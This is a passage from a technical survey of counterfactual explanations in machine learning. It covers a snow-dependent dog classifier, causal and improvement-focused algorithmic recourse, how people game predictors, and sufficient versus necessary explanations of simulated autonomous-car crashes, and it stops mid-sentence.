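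The search returns snow because it ranks features by sensitivity, meaning how much the score moves when a feature changes by a given amount. The change needed in a feature is the shortfall in the score divided by that feature's weight. The shortfall is the same for both features, so only the weights affect the ranking. For every dog this model misses, the smallest single change is to add snow, whether the photograph was grey, the dog was in an odd pose or a branch was in the way.

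CCE's limits on each concept would not prevent this, because the photograph has no snow and the search can add some. The same thing may have happened with the elephants and buildings in the planted-cause experiment.

The lack of snow did play a causal role, at least in the "but-for" sense. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition of a but-for cause: the event happened, some alternative to it would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller part of the event meets these conditions. The lack of snow qualifies because enough snow would have led to the right answer, and the low shape reading qualifies too. The researchers point out that counterfactual explanations use only but-for reasoning, which cannot distinguish between the two in this example.

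The right explanation depends on what we compare the photograph with. If we ask why the model rejected this dog when it accepts other dogs without snow, the answer is the shape reading. If we ask why it rejected this dog when it would have accepted an equally grey one in the snow, the answer is the lack of snow. An engineer investigating an unexpected failure is usually asking the first question. The search answers the second, because it compares the photograph only with the nearest input that gets a different label.

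*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes present features whose absence would change the outcome from absent features whose presence would change it. The grey cast belongs to the first group and the snow to the second. A search that looks only for the smallest change treats the two alike, although only the grey cast is a fault in the photograph.

### What one edit reveals about other cases

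An engineer who learns that snow would have corrected the label will probably expect snow to matter in other photographs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues asked when one explanation supports any conclusion about other cases.

They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the user already knows about it. Seeing the model's prediction on one case rules some of these out, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it reduces the number of combinations of outputs that the remaining functions can produce on a random sample of other cases. If it rules out none of these combinations, the user has learned nothing from it about the model's behaviour on that sample.

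How much we can learn about a model from an edit depends on whether the edit is guaranteed to be the smallest one. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual "weak" if it only has to have a different label. Weak counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth, because a function that flexible can match the edit and still give any outputs on the sample. This remains true for any finite number of explanations.

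A "strong" counterfactual is the nearest input with a different label. It is informative even for these flexible models, because every input closer to the original must keep the original label. But most search tools are heuristics, so they usually return weak counterfactuals. Freiesleben also points out that an edit that is not the smallest possible may include a change that did nothing. An applicant might read that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and been a man, even if her gender made no difference.

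Even a weak counterfactual can be informative if the user knows that the model is simple. Suppose the score changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, and the edited case has a score of 0.2. The score cannot reach zero at a distance of less than 0.05, so every input that close to the edited case gets the same label. Günther and colleagues show that a limit on the depth of a decision tree also works. They recommend giving users such information with the explanation.

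Being informative is a weak requirement, as they say themselves. In the snow example, the nearest input that flips the model's output is about 0.19 from the greyed photograph in straight-line distance, so a strong counterfactual would establish that the model rejects every input closer than that. The ordinary dog without snow is 0.6 away, so even with a guarantee that the edit is the smallest, the engineer would not know whether the model recognises ordinary dogs without snow. That is the fact that points to the greying as the problem.

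The theorem is less damaging to everyday debugging than it may sound, because it covers tabular data and concerns what a user can rule out with certainty. An engineer who thinks that some functions are much more likely than others could still learn something from a weak counterfactual, and Günther and colleagues accept that these explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. CCE also has an advantage because it edits activations just before a linear layer. A linear function is about as simple as a model can be, which may partly explain why CCE found the planted concepts so reliably. An edit to the pixels has to pass through the whole network, which is not guaranteed to be as simple.

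Another option is to prove that an edit works over a whole region of inputs. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) developed a method that finds a change along with the features that must stay fixed for it to work. Their small example is a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if the first two are both 1, or if the third is 1. The model outputs 0 for (1, 0, 0), and changing either the second or the third feature to 1 flips the output. Changing the third works whatever the other features are, while changing the second works only if the first stays at 1. In their experiments, the method was practical on tree ensembles and neural networks, and it generally changed no more features than popular counterfactual tools did.

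This reasoning shows that the smallest edit guarantees little in the dog model. Raising snow to 0.24 produces "dog" only if the shape reading is above 0.39, so it would fail on a slightly greyer photograph. Any snow reading above 0.5 produces "dog" whatever the shape. It is worrying that a high snow reading is enough, but this still does not identify the greying as the cause of the error.

### The reply: the snow weight is a real defect

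A picture with a snow reading of 0.6 and no trace of a dog's outline would score +0.3, so the model would label an empty snowfield "dog". A defender of concept edits can reply that this is the kind of fault they want to find. The edit explains the greyed photograph poorly, but it correctly reveals that the model depends on snow. Delzer and Bender argue more generally that a meaningful counterfactual shows which features matter to a model's decision, while an adversarial change gives no information about the concepts the model relies on.

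This reply is right about the model, but it does not explain the original error. If an engineer removed the defect by setting the snow weight to zero, the greyed photograph would still score −0.7, because it contains no snow. The repair would stop the model from labelling snowfields as dogs but would not help with grey photographs.

Retraining might do more. If the model relied on snow because the training pictures made it an easy shortcut, it may have learned too little about shape. A model trained without the shortcut might use 5 × shape − 1.5, which would give the greyed dog a score of +0.5. The reliance on snow would then be part of the reason for the error, through its effect on training. But retraining could just as well leave the shape weight at 2. The edit is the same either way, so the engineer cannot tell from it which would happen.

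The reply also assumes that dependence on an irrelevant feature is a defect, which is not always true. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes "suppressor" variables, which carry no information about the target but help a model interpret other features. In one example, a measurement X₁ equals the target minus an unrelated disturbance X₂, and the model receives both. Its best prediction is their sum, which cancels the disturbance. If the target is 1 and the disturbance is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the sum is 1.

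Suppose that a counterfactual search lowers X₂ from 3 to 1 and leaves X₁ unchanged. The sum becomes −1 and the prediction flips. An engineer could take this as proof that the model relies on an irrelevant feature, and remove X₂. The model would then have only the disturbed measurement, and would do worse.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a similar two-feature problem, in which correlated noise affects both features but only one is related to the target. The nearest counterfactual always changes the unrelated feature as well. At the noise levels in the paper's illustration, it changes the unrelated feature slightly more than the related one.

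Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in image classification. Snow might be one for the dog model. If glare from snow lowers the shape readings of all animals, a snow weight that adds something back would be a sensible correction. An engineer could check by testing the model on pictures of other animals in the snow. If it labels them as dogs, the snow weight is a defect, but if it labels them correctly, removing the weight could create new errors on dogs in the snow.

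## The recourse view: changing the prediction versus changing what it predicts

A search over a model's inputs cannot establish how snow relates to animals, so it cannot show whether the weight the model gives to snow is a defect. The same gap has practical consequences for recourse, which is advice to a person on how to act so that an unfavourable automated decision becomes favourable. A refused applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation has to act in the world, where changing one feature can change others. Those actions may also improve the applicant's score without making them a better borrower.

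### From the nearest profile to the cheapest action

The basic search returns a profile that the model would have accepted. Karimi and colleagues replace it with a search for the cheapest action that leads to acceptance:

minimise cost(A) over all feasible actions A, subject to h(x_A) = y′

Here A is a set of interventions, and x_A is the person's features after those interventions and all their downstream effects. In the loan example, A is the $10,000 raise, and x_A includes the resulting increase in savings. Adding $5,000 to the balance instead takes about twice as much effort when each change is measured as a share of that feature's range.

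They also fitted a causal model to four features from the German credit records. One man, aged 32, had $1,938 of credit over 24 months, and the classifier labelled him a risk. The nearest accepted profile was the same man at 38. The action that took the least effort was to apply a year later for $800 less. In the causal model, the size of a loan affects its length, so the term fell to 22 months without any separate action. By their measure, this advice took 42% less effort than waiting six years.

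For 50 people whom the model had classed as risks, advice taken from the nearest profile required on average 39% more effort than the easiest action with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. The easiest action cannot require more effort than any other, so only the size of the gap is a finding. That size depends on the formula used to measure effort and on the fitted linear relations.

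Advice that ignores downstream effects can also fail outright. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who want a higher predicted rice yield and can choose only where to put the paddy. Following a counterfactual, they might put it on higher ground, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, which could cancel the benefit.

Causal advice is only as reliable as the causal model behind it, and data may not be enough to identify the right model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) gives two causal models that make the same predictions for every possible observation and experiment but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular person. Each person has a hidden number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to K. In some circumstances, the first model sets a feature equal to that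 number, while the second sets it to K minus that number. Both produce the same even spread across a population. But for someone whose hidden number is 0, the same action would set the feature to 0 under the first model and to K under the second.

"Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge" concludes that recourse can in general be guaranteed only if the true causal equations are known, unless nothing else depends on the features the person changes. It instead proposes finding advice that works with high probability, either by averaging over many plausible equations or by estimating the effect of an action on similar people.

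### Winning acceptance without improving

A search for the easiest action still aims only to change the prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that an action can do this without changing the target. Suppose that defensive drivers tend to own minivans, and an insurer's model has learned to predict a lower risk for minivans. A driver who buys one gets a better prediction but doesn't drive any better. This is gaming, which means changing the prediction without changing the target in the same direction. The paper calls recourse "meaningful" only if the action improves both the prediction and the target.

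The same researchers developed the idea in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, using the example of a hospital that screens visitors who have no recent Covid test. The model predicts infection from vaccination and symptoms. Taking cough drops may change the prediction but doesn't affect whether the visitor is infected, while getting vaccinated changes the risk of infection.

They attach numbers to this example, exaggerated enough to make the pattern obvious. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms match infection 95% of the time. A model trained on 2,000 simulated visitors admits anyone for whom this score is positive:

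score = 3.7 × vaccinated + 5.1 × symptom-free − 4.3

A visitor without symptoms scores at least +0.8 and a visitor with symptoms scores at most −0.6, so symptoms alone determine who gets in. The example assigns a cost of 0.1 to removing symptoms and 0.5 to vaccination. Causal recourse therefore recommends that everyone the model refuses use cough drops to remove their symptoms.

About 95 of every 100 refused visitors are infected. If all 100 take cough drops, the model admits all 100 and is right about only the 5 it had wrongly refused. The edit repairs the prediction for those 5 visitors but games the model for the other 95. Because the search doesn't use the target, it treats all 100 alike.

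The hospital then retrains the model on a mixture of visitors from before and after the advice. Symptoms now say less about infection, and the new score is:

score = 4.1 × vaccinated + 3.3 × symptom-free − 4.8

An unvaccinated visitor without symptoms now scores −1.5 and is still refused entry. Cough drops get visitors in only if they were already vaccinated, and under the example's probabilities, such visitors make up about 13% of those originally refused.

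One could redesign the model so that people gain nothing by gaming it, but it would then rely less on symptoms, which are highly predictive. The researchers prefer to leave the model alone and change the advice.

### Improvement confidence and the acceptance bound

ICR looks for the cheapest action that is likely enough to make the target favourable. It measures this likelihood by the improvement confidence:

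γ(a) = P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x_before)

Here a is the action, x_before is the person's original features, and Y_after is 1 if the target is favourable after the action. The person seeking advice can choose how high γ must be.

There are two ways to estimate it. The individual version needs the full causal equations. The group version averages over people who share all the features the action cannot affect. It needs only the causal graph (which variables affect which) and the assumption that no hidden factor affects more than one of these variables.

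In the Covid example, vaccination can affect both infection and symptoms, so the group is everyone and γ is 0.91. For an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, the individual calculation gives about 0.995. This visitor is almost certainly infected, given the symptoms, and in this simple model anyone infected while unvaccinated would have been healthy if vaccinated. Real vaccination does not cure an existing infection, so the advice would help only on a later visit. For cough drops, γ is about 0.005, the chance that this visitor was never infected.

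Improving is of limited use to a visitor if the hospital still refuses them. The researchers therefore derive a minimum probability of acceptance from γ. Suppose the model's score is a probability, and its average after the action equals γ. Let t be the threshold for acceptance and η the share of people accepted. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people score at most t, so γ can be no larger than η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives:

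η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, so at least 90% will be accepted. The guarantee falls to 50% with γ = 0.75 and to zero with γ = 0.5. For vaccination in the Covid example, the bound is 82%, and the original model would accept about 87%.

The bound requires the average score to equal γ. An optimal model meets this condition for the group version if there are no hidden common causes and the action doesn't produce people unlike any in the training data. The individual version may need a different model, because γ depends on the person's original features and an ordinary model uses only the new ones.

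An ordinary model, which uses only a person's new features, can lose information about the target that the original features provided. Suppose a first feature leads to the target, and the target leads to a second feature. Each step adds 0 or 1, and the second feature cannot exceed 2. Someone with features 0 and 2 must have gained 1 at both steps, so their target was 1. If they raise the first feature to 1, the target rises to 2 and the second feature stays at 2. But the new features, 1 and 2, fit a target of either 1 or 2. The researchers propose using the original record when reassessing the person.

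### How the three kinds of advice performed

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* compares nearest counterfactuals, causal recourse and ICR on four simulated datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people per dataset. The researchers wrote the causal equations themselves, so they could calculate whether each person's target was favourable after the action. Two datasets are abstract. In the third, the task is to predict programmers' skill from their education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The fourth is a larger version of the Covid example.

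The table shows results for the individual versions of causal recourse and ICR at a target confidence of 0.95. "Refitted models" are new models trained on the original data, with similar accuracy.

| Dataset | Advice | Target favourable afterwards | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, causes only | Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 67% | 2.44 |
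| | ICR | 95% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Abstract, one effect of the target | Nearest counterfactual | 17% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 73% | 2.18 |
| | ICR | 96% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | ICR | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 99% | 0.54 |
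| | ICR | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

The first two methods recommended gaming where it was possible and low-cost. On the programming data, they recommended changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code), and none of those applicants became skilled. ICR recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, at about 100 times the cost of causal recourse. The researchers had set the cost of a commit at 0.0001 and the cost of one unit of education or experience at 5. The experiment therefore shows what these methods recommend when gaming is low-cost, but not how often it is low-cost in real life.

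The researchers describe nearest-counterfactual and causal-recourse advice as unlikely to work after the model is refitted. That overstates the results, since refitted models accepted most of the people who followed the advice. The failures also don't reliably indicate gaming. Causal recourse failed a third of the time on the first dataset, where gaming was impossible, and almost never on the Covid data, where nobody improved. The failures more likely occur because these methods recommend just enough change to cross the threshold, which a slightly different model may put elsewhere.

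### What happens when many people follow the advice

A stricter test is to retrain the model on people who have already acted on its advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, ran this test on five kinds of simulated data and on a model of first-year college grades fitted to real records. A third of the new training data came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for people following nearest counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. Acceptance rates for people following ICR did not change in any setting. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers had made gaming the option that took less effort.

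They prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can undermine itself in only two ways. The first is by telling people to change an effect of the target, such as GitHub activity. If many applicants use tools that generate daily commits, activity stops being a sign of skill and the next model no longer uses it. The second is that even advice to change a genuine cause can fail if effects of the target influenced who received it.

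In their example of this, some applicants have a degree and others don't. Among those with degrees, 55% are qualified, so the model accepts them all. Among those without, GitHub activity shows exactly who is qualified, so the model rejects only unqualified people, who are advised to get a degree. The degree helps, but only about 18% of this group become qualified. Once they make up 20% of the training data, the qualified share of degree-holders drops to about 43%, below the 50% threshold. The new model therefore rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed the advice.

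The advice in this example was poor to begin with. A method that required high individual improvement confidence would not have recommended a degree that works for 18% of the people who take it. The example shows the risk of basing advice on group averages, since the average effect of a degree looks much better than its effect on the people the model refuses.

Improvement cannot guarantee acceptance when places are limited. Suppose a college has 20 places for 100 applicants and tells 30 of those it refused how to reach the current cut-off. If they all succeed, 50 people will meet the cut-off for 20 places, and the college will have to raise it. Jabbari (2026) studies this problem in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, using a scoring model that never changes. Jabbari's method chooses whom to advise and what score they should aim for, allowing for the later rise in the cut-off. In experiments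 on four real and two synthetic datasets, this advice succeeded more often than advice to aim for the original cut-off. Giving each person their own target could raise the success rate further, but would require more effort from applicants.

These methods settle on a model first and then work out the advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, from July 2026, designs the two together. It starts with a linear model and calculates the action that would most improve each person's score after subtracting the action's cost. It then uses a causal graph to predict how the action changes both the features and the target, retrains the model on the altered data, and repeats. The aim is a stable model, meaning one that doesn't change when retrained on the effects of its own advice.

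The researchers tested this on simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The stable models had lower prediction error on the altered data than a model trained once on the original data, and their advantage grew as actions became easier to take. But when actions were easy, full retraining never converged on the simulated loan data, and a version that took small steps did better. The proof of convergence covers only actions so hard to take that people would barely change.

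A weakness of the Taiwan test is that the researchers replaced the clients' actual defaults with probabilities that a logistic regression estimated from the same features. "Improvement" on these data therefore means a change in another model's estimate, which is close to the confusion between prediction and target that the method aims to avoid.

### Faithful to the model or faithful to the world

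*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* describes a bank's promise to honour gaming as a binding commitment to misclassify people. But hiding the possibility of gaming would also hide a fact about the model. In their 2021 paper, König and colleagues resolve this by separating two uses of explanations. Explanations for audit must be as faithful to the model as possible, because an auditor wants to know whether the model meets standards such as fairness and how it behaves on unusual cases. Advice to an applicant must be faithful to the real-world process that produces the target, and it can leave out much of what the model does. König and colleagues would give audit explanations to anyone who asks, but would guarantee results only for advice that leads to real improvement.

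Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that advice should also account for the time that actions take to have an effect.

König and colleagues developed the distinction mainly for people seeking more favorable decisions. Applying it to model errors is an inference from their work, but it helps sort the edits an engineer might find. The table uses the example of a screening model that refuses a visitor.

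| | Target stays the same | Target improves |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction becomes favourable | A different country of origin, or cough drops. Bad advice, but good evidence for an auditor that the model relies on something that does not affect infection. | A vaccination that prevents infection and therefore symptoms. Good advice, but weak evidence of a fault, since the prediction should change. |
| Prediction stays unfavourable | A different coat. Useless as advice. An auditor learns that the model ignores coats in this case, as it should. | A vaccination that prevents infection in someone who still coughs for another reason. A real benefit that the model fails to recognise, which an auditor would want to know. |

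Now suppose the visitor was never infected, so the refusal was an error. Because their target is already favourable and cannot improve, every edit that corrects this error must be in the top left cell, where recourse researchers put gaming. Telling the visitor to take cough drops would still be bad advice, because it makes them responsible for hiding the model's mistake and the cough drops may not work on the next version of the model. Contesting the decision would make more sense. The same edit is useful to an auditor because it identifies a feature that the refusal depended on.

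The two examples in the cell differ in whether the model should depend on that feature. In an example from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, country of origin predicts infection only because it is associated with the type of vaccine people received. A model given the vaccine type would not need the country, so the original model's reliance on country is a fault that an engineer can fix. Coughing is different because infection causes it. If hay fever makes an uninfected visitor cough, removing the cough corrects the output and shows that the model relied on it. Yet in the numerical example, no model given only vaccination and symptoms can do better than to follow the symptoms. The error comes from missing information about hay fever, and an engineer who removed the reliance on coughing would cause many more errors than they fixed.

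König and colleagues note that audit and recourse would converge if a model could predict accurately from causes of the target alone. This is a sensible aim for a lender, but image classifiers cannot meet it. No edit to a photograph changes which animal stood in front of the camera, so every edit that corrects an image classifier is in the left-hand column, whether it adds stripes to a faint zebra or snow to a dog. Stripes are good evidence because being a zebra produces them, while snow happened to surround the dogs in the training pictures. An engineer has to know this already or learn it by testing the classifier on dogs and zebras in unfamiliar places.

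## The causal-analysis view: what reproduces a failure and what prevents it

Engineers who test self-driving software in a simulator can change the scene and run it again. After a crash, they can ask which parts of the scene are enough to make it happen again, and which parts they would have to remove to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, call these two aims reproduction and avoidance. They argue that knowing how to reproduce a failure does not tell an engineer how to prevent it, or vice versa. If they are right, a correct repair and a correct diagnosis can involve different parts of the scene.

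The definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular past events. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in a forest when one match would be enough. Neither match is a but-for cause of the fire, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. One match is enough to reproduce the fire, but preventing it means removing both.

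### Sufficient and necessary explanations

The running example is a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with numbered obstacles. Let V be the set of obstacles in a scene where the car crashed. For any subset S of V, let crash(S) be 1 if the same crash happens with only the obstacles in S on the track, and 0 otherwise.

- A sufficient explanation is a set S for which crash(S) = 1, and which has no smaller set inside it that also gives 1.
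- A necessary explanation is a set N for which crash(V without N) = 0, and which has no smaller set inside it whose removal also gives 0.

The search for a sufficient explanation adds obstacles back to an empty track, while the search for a necessary explanation removes them from the full scene.

"The same crash" means that the car hits the same obstacle. In one scene, Elimelech and colleagues removed an obstacle and the car then crashed into another. If any crash counted, the remaining obstacles would seem to explain the first crash, although they produced a different one. Under this definition, a necessary explanation is guaranteed to prevent only the original crash, and the car may still hit something else.

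In the main example from Yaacov and colleagues, the car hits obstacle 6. They report these results:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are therefore a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation. An engineer who knew only that 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient might remove obstacle 3, but the car would still crash because obstacle 1 has the same effect. If the engineer instead knew only that removing 1 and 3 prevents the crash, they might try to reproduce it with just those two obstacles on the track, and the car would not crash.

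A simple rule would produce all six results: the car crashes if 5 and 6 are present and at least one of 1 and 3 is too. Yaacov and colleagues give no such rule, so it serves here only as an illustration. Under it, removing obstacle 5 alone would also prevent the crash. A search for the smallest repair could return obstacle 5 and never mention 1 or 3. (Removing 6 would work as well, but they set that answer aside as uninteresting because 6 is the obstacle the car hits.)

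### When one kind of explanation reveals the other

The claim that neither answer follows from the other holds for single explanations but not for complete lists. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the complete lists of both kinds determine each other, provided that "sufficient" means the outcome stays the same whatever the other features are. Under the illustrative rule, an engineer has to break every sufficient set to prevent the crash, which means removing at least one obstacle from {3, 5, 6} and at least one from {1, 5, 6}. The minimal ways to do this are to remove 5, to remove 6, or to remove 1 and 3 together. The same reasoning in reverse recovers the two sufficient sets.

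A neural network need not follow such a simple rule. The crash analysis tests whether a set of obstacles is sufficient only with all the others removed, so putting one back could prevent the crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash whose only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Removing only obstacle 0 also prevents it, as does removing only obstacle 5. So the car crashes with only 7, 8 and 9 on the track, and with all the obstacles there, but not with all except 0. The remaining obstacles presumably make it take a different path. A complete list of sufficient explanations for this crash would therefore omit two of the obstacles whose removal prevents it.

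Image classifiers can behave in the same way. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels in a photograph that was enough for a network to answer "ladybug". Revealing a few more pixels changed the answer to "adolescent newt", although the network labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". Kelly and Chockler prove that if a classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the input never undoes the answer, every sufficient set shares at least one element with every necessary set. Without that property, a repair can lie entirely outside a set that reproduces the failure.

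### Degree of responsibility

Checking every set of obstacles quickly becomes impractical, since 15 obstacles already allow 32,768 combinations. Yaacov and colleagues therefore guide their search with the degree of responsibility, a measure that Chockler and Halpern introduced in *Responsibility and Blame*. For obstacle i it is:

responsibility(i) = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains i)

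If no necessary explanation contains the obstacle, its responsibility is 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so its responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, six voters would have had to switch to change the result, so each of the 11 votes has a responsibility of 1/6. Under the illustrative crash rule, obstacles 5 and 6 score 1, obstacles 1 and 3 score 1/2, and any others score 0.

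The search for a necessary explanation has five steps:

1. Run a fixed number of simulations (50 in the main tests), each with a random selection of obstacles changed. Use only obstacles that the car observed and that an engineer could move.
2. Keep the selections that ended the crash, and discard any that contain a smaller successful one.
3. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the selections that remain.
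4. Remove the highest-ranked obstacle from the original scene, then the top two, and so on until the crash stops.
5. Look within the removed set for a smaller one that still stops it.

This always produces a valid necessary explanation if removing every movable obstacle would end the crash. Poor estimates of responsibility slow the search but don't make its result wrong.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the search on 15 kinds of track in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. They did not let it remove the obstacle the car had hit. The search needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. On one track it cut the number of runs from 447 to 97, and on another only from 340 to 324.

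Responsibility does little to distinguish obstacles when many are decisive. In the crash that obstacles 7, 8 and 9 reproduce, those three score 1, but so do obstacles 0 and 5. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues instead score each obstacle 1 / (1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving it that prevents the crash. By this measure, obstacle 8 scores 0.90, 9 scores 0.66 and 7 scores 0.55, while 5 and 0 score 0.38 and 0.36. The three obstacles that reproduce the crash are therefore also the ones that need the smallest changes to prevent it. Across their tests, ranking obstacles by this score also found sufficient explanations in fewer runs than ranking them by responsibility. The size of a repair can thus help identify what reproduces a failure, though it isn't guaranteed to.

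### Finding repairs with necessary explanations

Yaacov and colleagues also tested whether necessary explanations help to find repairs. Each method had a fixed number of simulation runs to find a scene close to the original but without the original crash. Their method uses a third of its runs to find necessary explanations. For each remaining run, it picks one at random and shifts only the obstacles in that explanation.

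They compared it with a random search and with DeCaF, a counterfactual method designed for debugging simulations of computer-controlled machines (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026, *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*). DeCaF learns from earlier runs to predict which inputs will pass, then looks for a passing input near the failed one.

In the simpler simulator, with 400 runs, the method based on necessary explanations and random search succeeded every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. The differences were clearer in the other simulator. On its straight road, with 100 runs, the method based on necessary explanations succeeded in 70–80% of scenes, random search in 30–45% and DeCaF in 15–35%.

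The new method also made smaller changes in almost every setting. On one track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. Some of this advantage probably comes from moving fewer obstacles. DeCaF may also have been at a disadvantage because Ghazal and colleagues built it for signals that vary over time, such as throttle and braking. The comparison is good evidence that necessary explanations help engineers find repairs, but it does not test whether they explain why the network steered badly.

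### Where other counterfactual methods fit

Most counterfactual methods identify only what would prevent a failure. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* uses nine formal requirements to distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation, and shows that nearly all existing methods produce just one type, "local credulous sufficient reasons". These are "local" because each explains one case, and "credulous" because the new feature values change the output in that case but might not do so in others.

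The paper's example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading and the mountains for one who likes skiing. Skiing is a "credulous" reason because it rules out the cinema in this case. A "sceptical" reason would have to rule out the cinema in every case, but the classifier still chooses the cinema for a skier on a mild day.

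A practical advantage of credulous reasons is that one always exists. The paper proves that no method can answer every case if each answer must name features the case already has and guarantee a different output however those features change. A tool that always returns an edit must give up one of these requirements.

Readers who move between these papers need to watch the word "sufficient", which has three different meanings:

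| Work | "Sufficient" | "Necessary" |
|---|---|---|
| Yaacov and colleagues | Enough to cause the failure when everything else is gone | Removing it ends the failure |
| *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* | Enough to change the output | Present now, and changing it changes the output |
| Ghazal and colleagues | Enough to restore correct behaviour while other inputs vary | Undoing it brings the failure back |

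The necessary explanations in the crash analysis are closest to the "necessary reasons" in the axiomatic classification. If an obstacle can only be present or absent, they also amount to ordinary counterfactual explanations, because the only possible change is to remove it. The classification covers only how an outcome could have been different, so it leaves out the sufficient explanations of a crash. A standard counterfactual tool can therefore show an engineer how to avoid a failure, but not what is enough to reproduce it.

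Ignatiev and colleagues prove a related result about what a correcting edit explains. In their three-feature example, the second and third features, both 0, explain the original output. After an edit sets the second feature to 1, the first and second features explain the new output. The edit is therefore part of the explanation of the new output, but it leaves out the third feature, which helps explain the original one. Likewise, adding snow to the greyed photograph of a dog explains why the model accepts the snowy version.

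### Causes in the scene, not in the network

The crash analysis requires a list of things that an engineer could remove. Obstacles can be removed, but a track must have some shape, so Elimelech and colleagues hold the shape fixed and treat it as an unstated part of every explanation. If the network handles sharp bends badly, an explanation can list the obstacles on the bend but not the bend itself.

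It is less clear what it means to remove part of a photograph. Kelly and Chockler set the masked pixels to zero in their experiments, and another fill value might produce a different label. The new label may also be no better than the old one, because their definition requires only that the label change, whereas a repair has to make it correct. For one photograph that a network had wrongly labelled "ox", masking the pixels that were both sufficient and necessary for that label changed it to "moped".

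The method also requires a simulator that engineers can run hundreds of times with the same result for the same scene. In the earlier study by Elimelech and colleagues, an exhaustive search for a sufficient explanation took a median of 64 runs with 6 obstacles and 1,152 with 15. A search guided by responsibility reduced the median for 15 obstacles to 399. That many runs is practical in simulation, but to explain a real crash, engineers would first have to reconstruct it accurately.

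All of these methods treat the network as a black box, so they explain the failure in terms of the input. Suppose one network crashes because its training included few narrow gaps, and another because one of its layers merges obstacles that are close together. If both crashed in the same scenes, the analysis would return the same obstacles for both. The first network might need more training data and the second a different design, but an engineer would have to examine their training and internal computation to find this out.

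## Whether edits should be limited to realistic and changeable features

The crash searches could move obstacles but not the track, so they could not have identified a sharp bend as the cause. Many counterfactual methods also restrict their edits. Some return only cases that could realistically occur (plausibility), and some change only features that the person concerned can change (actionability). Both limits make sense for advice, because someone has to be able to follow it. When diagnosing an error, however, these limits can exclude the correct explanation as well as misleading ones.

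### How the limits work

Karimi and colleagues describe three ways to enforce plausibility. The loosest keeps each feature within its possible range, which rules out a negative age. A stricter one requires the edited case to lie where real cases are common, and another requires it to match or resemble an actual record. Rules can also forbid impossible combinations of values. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) borrow such rules from data cleaning because they found that leading methods often return unrealistic cases.

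Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, add a density requirement to the basic search:

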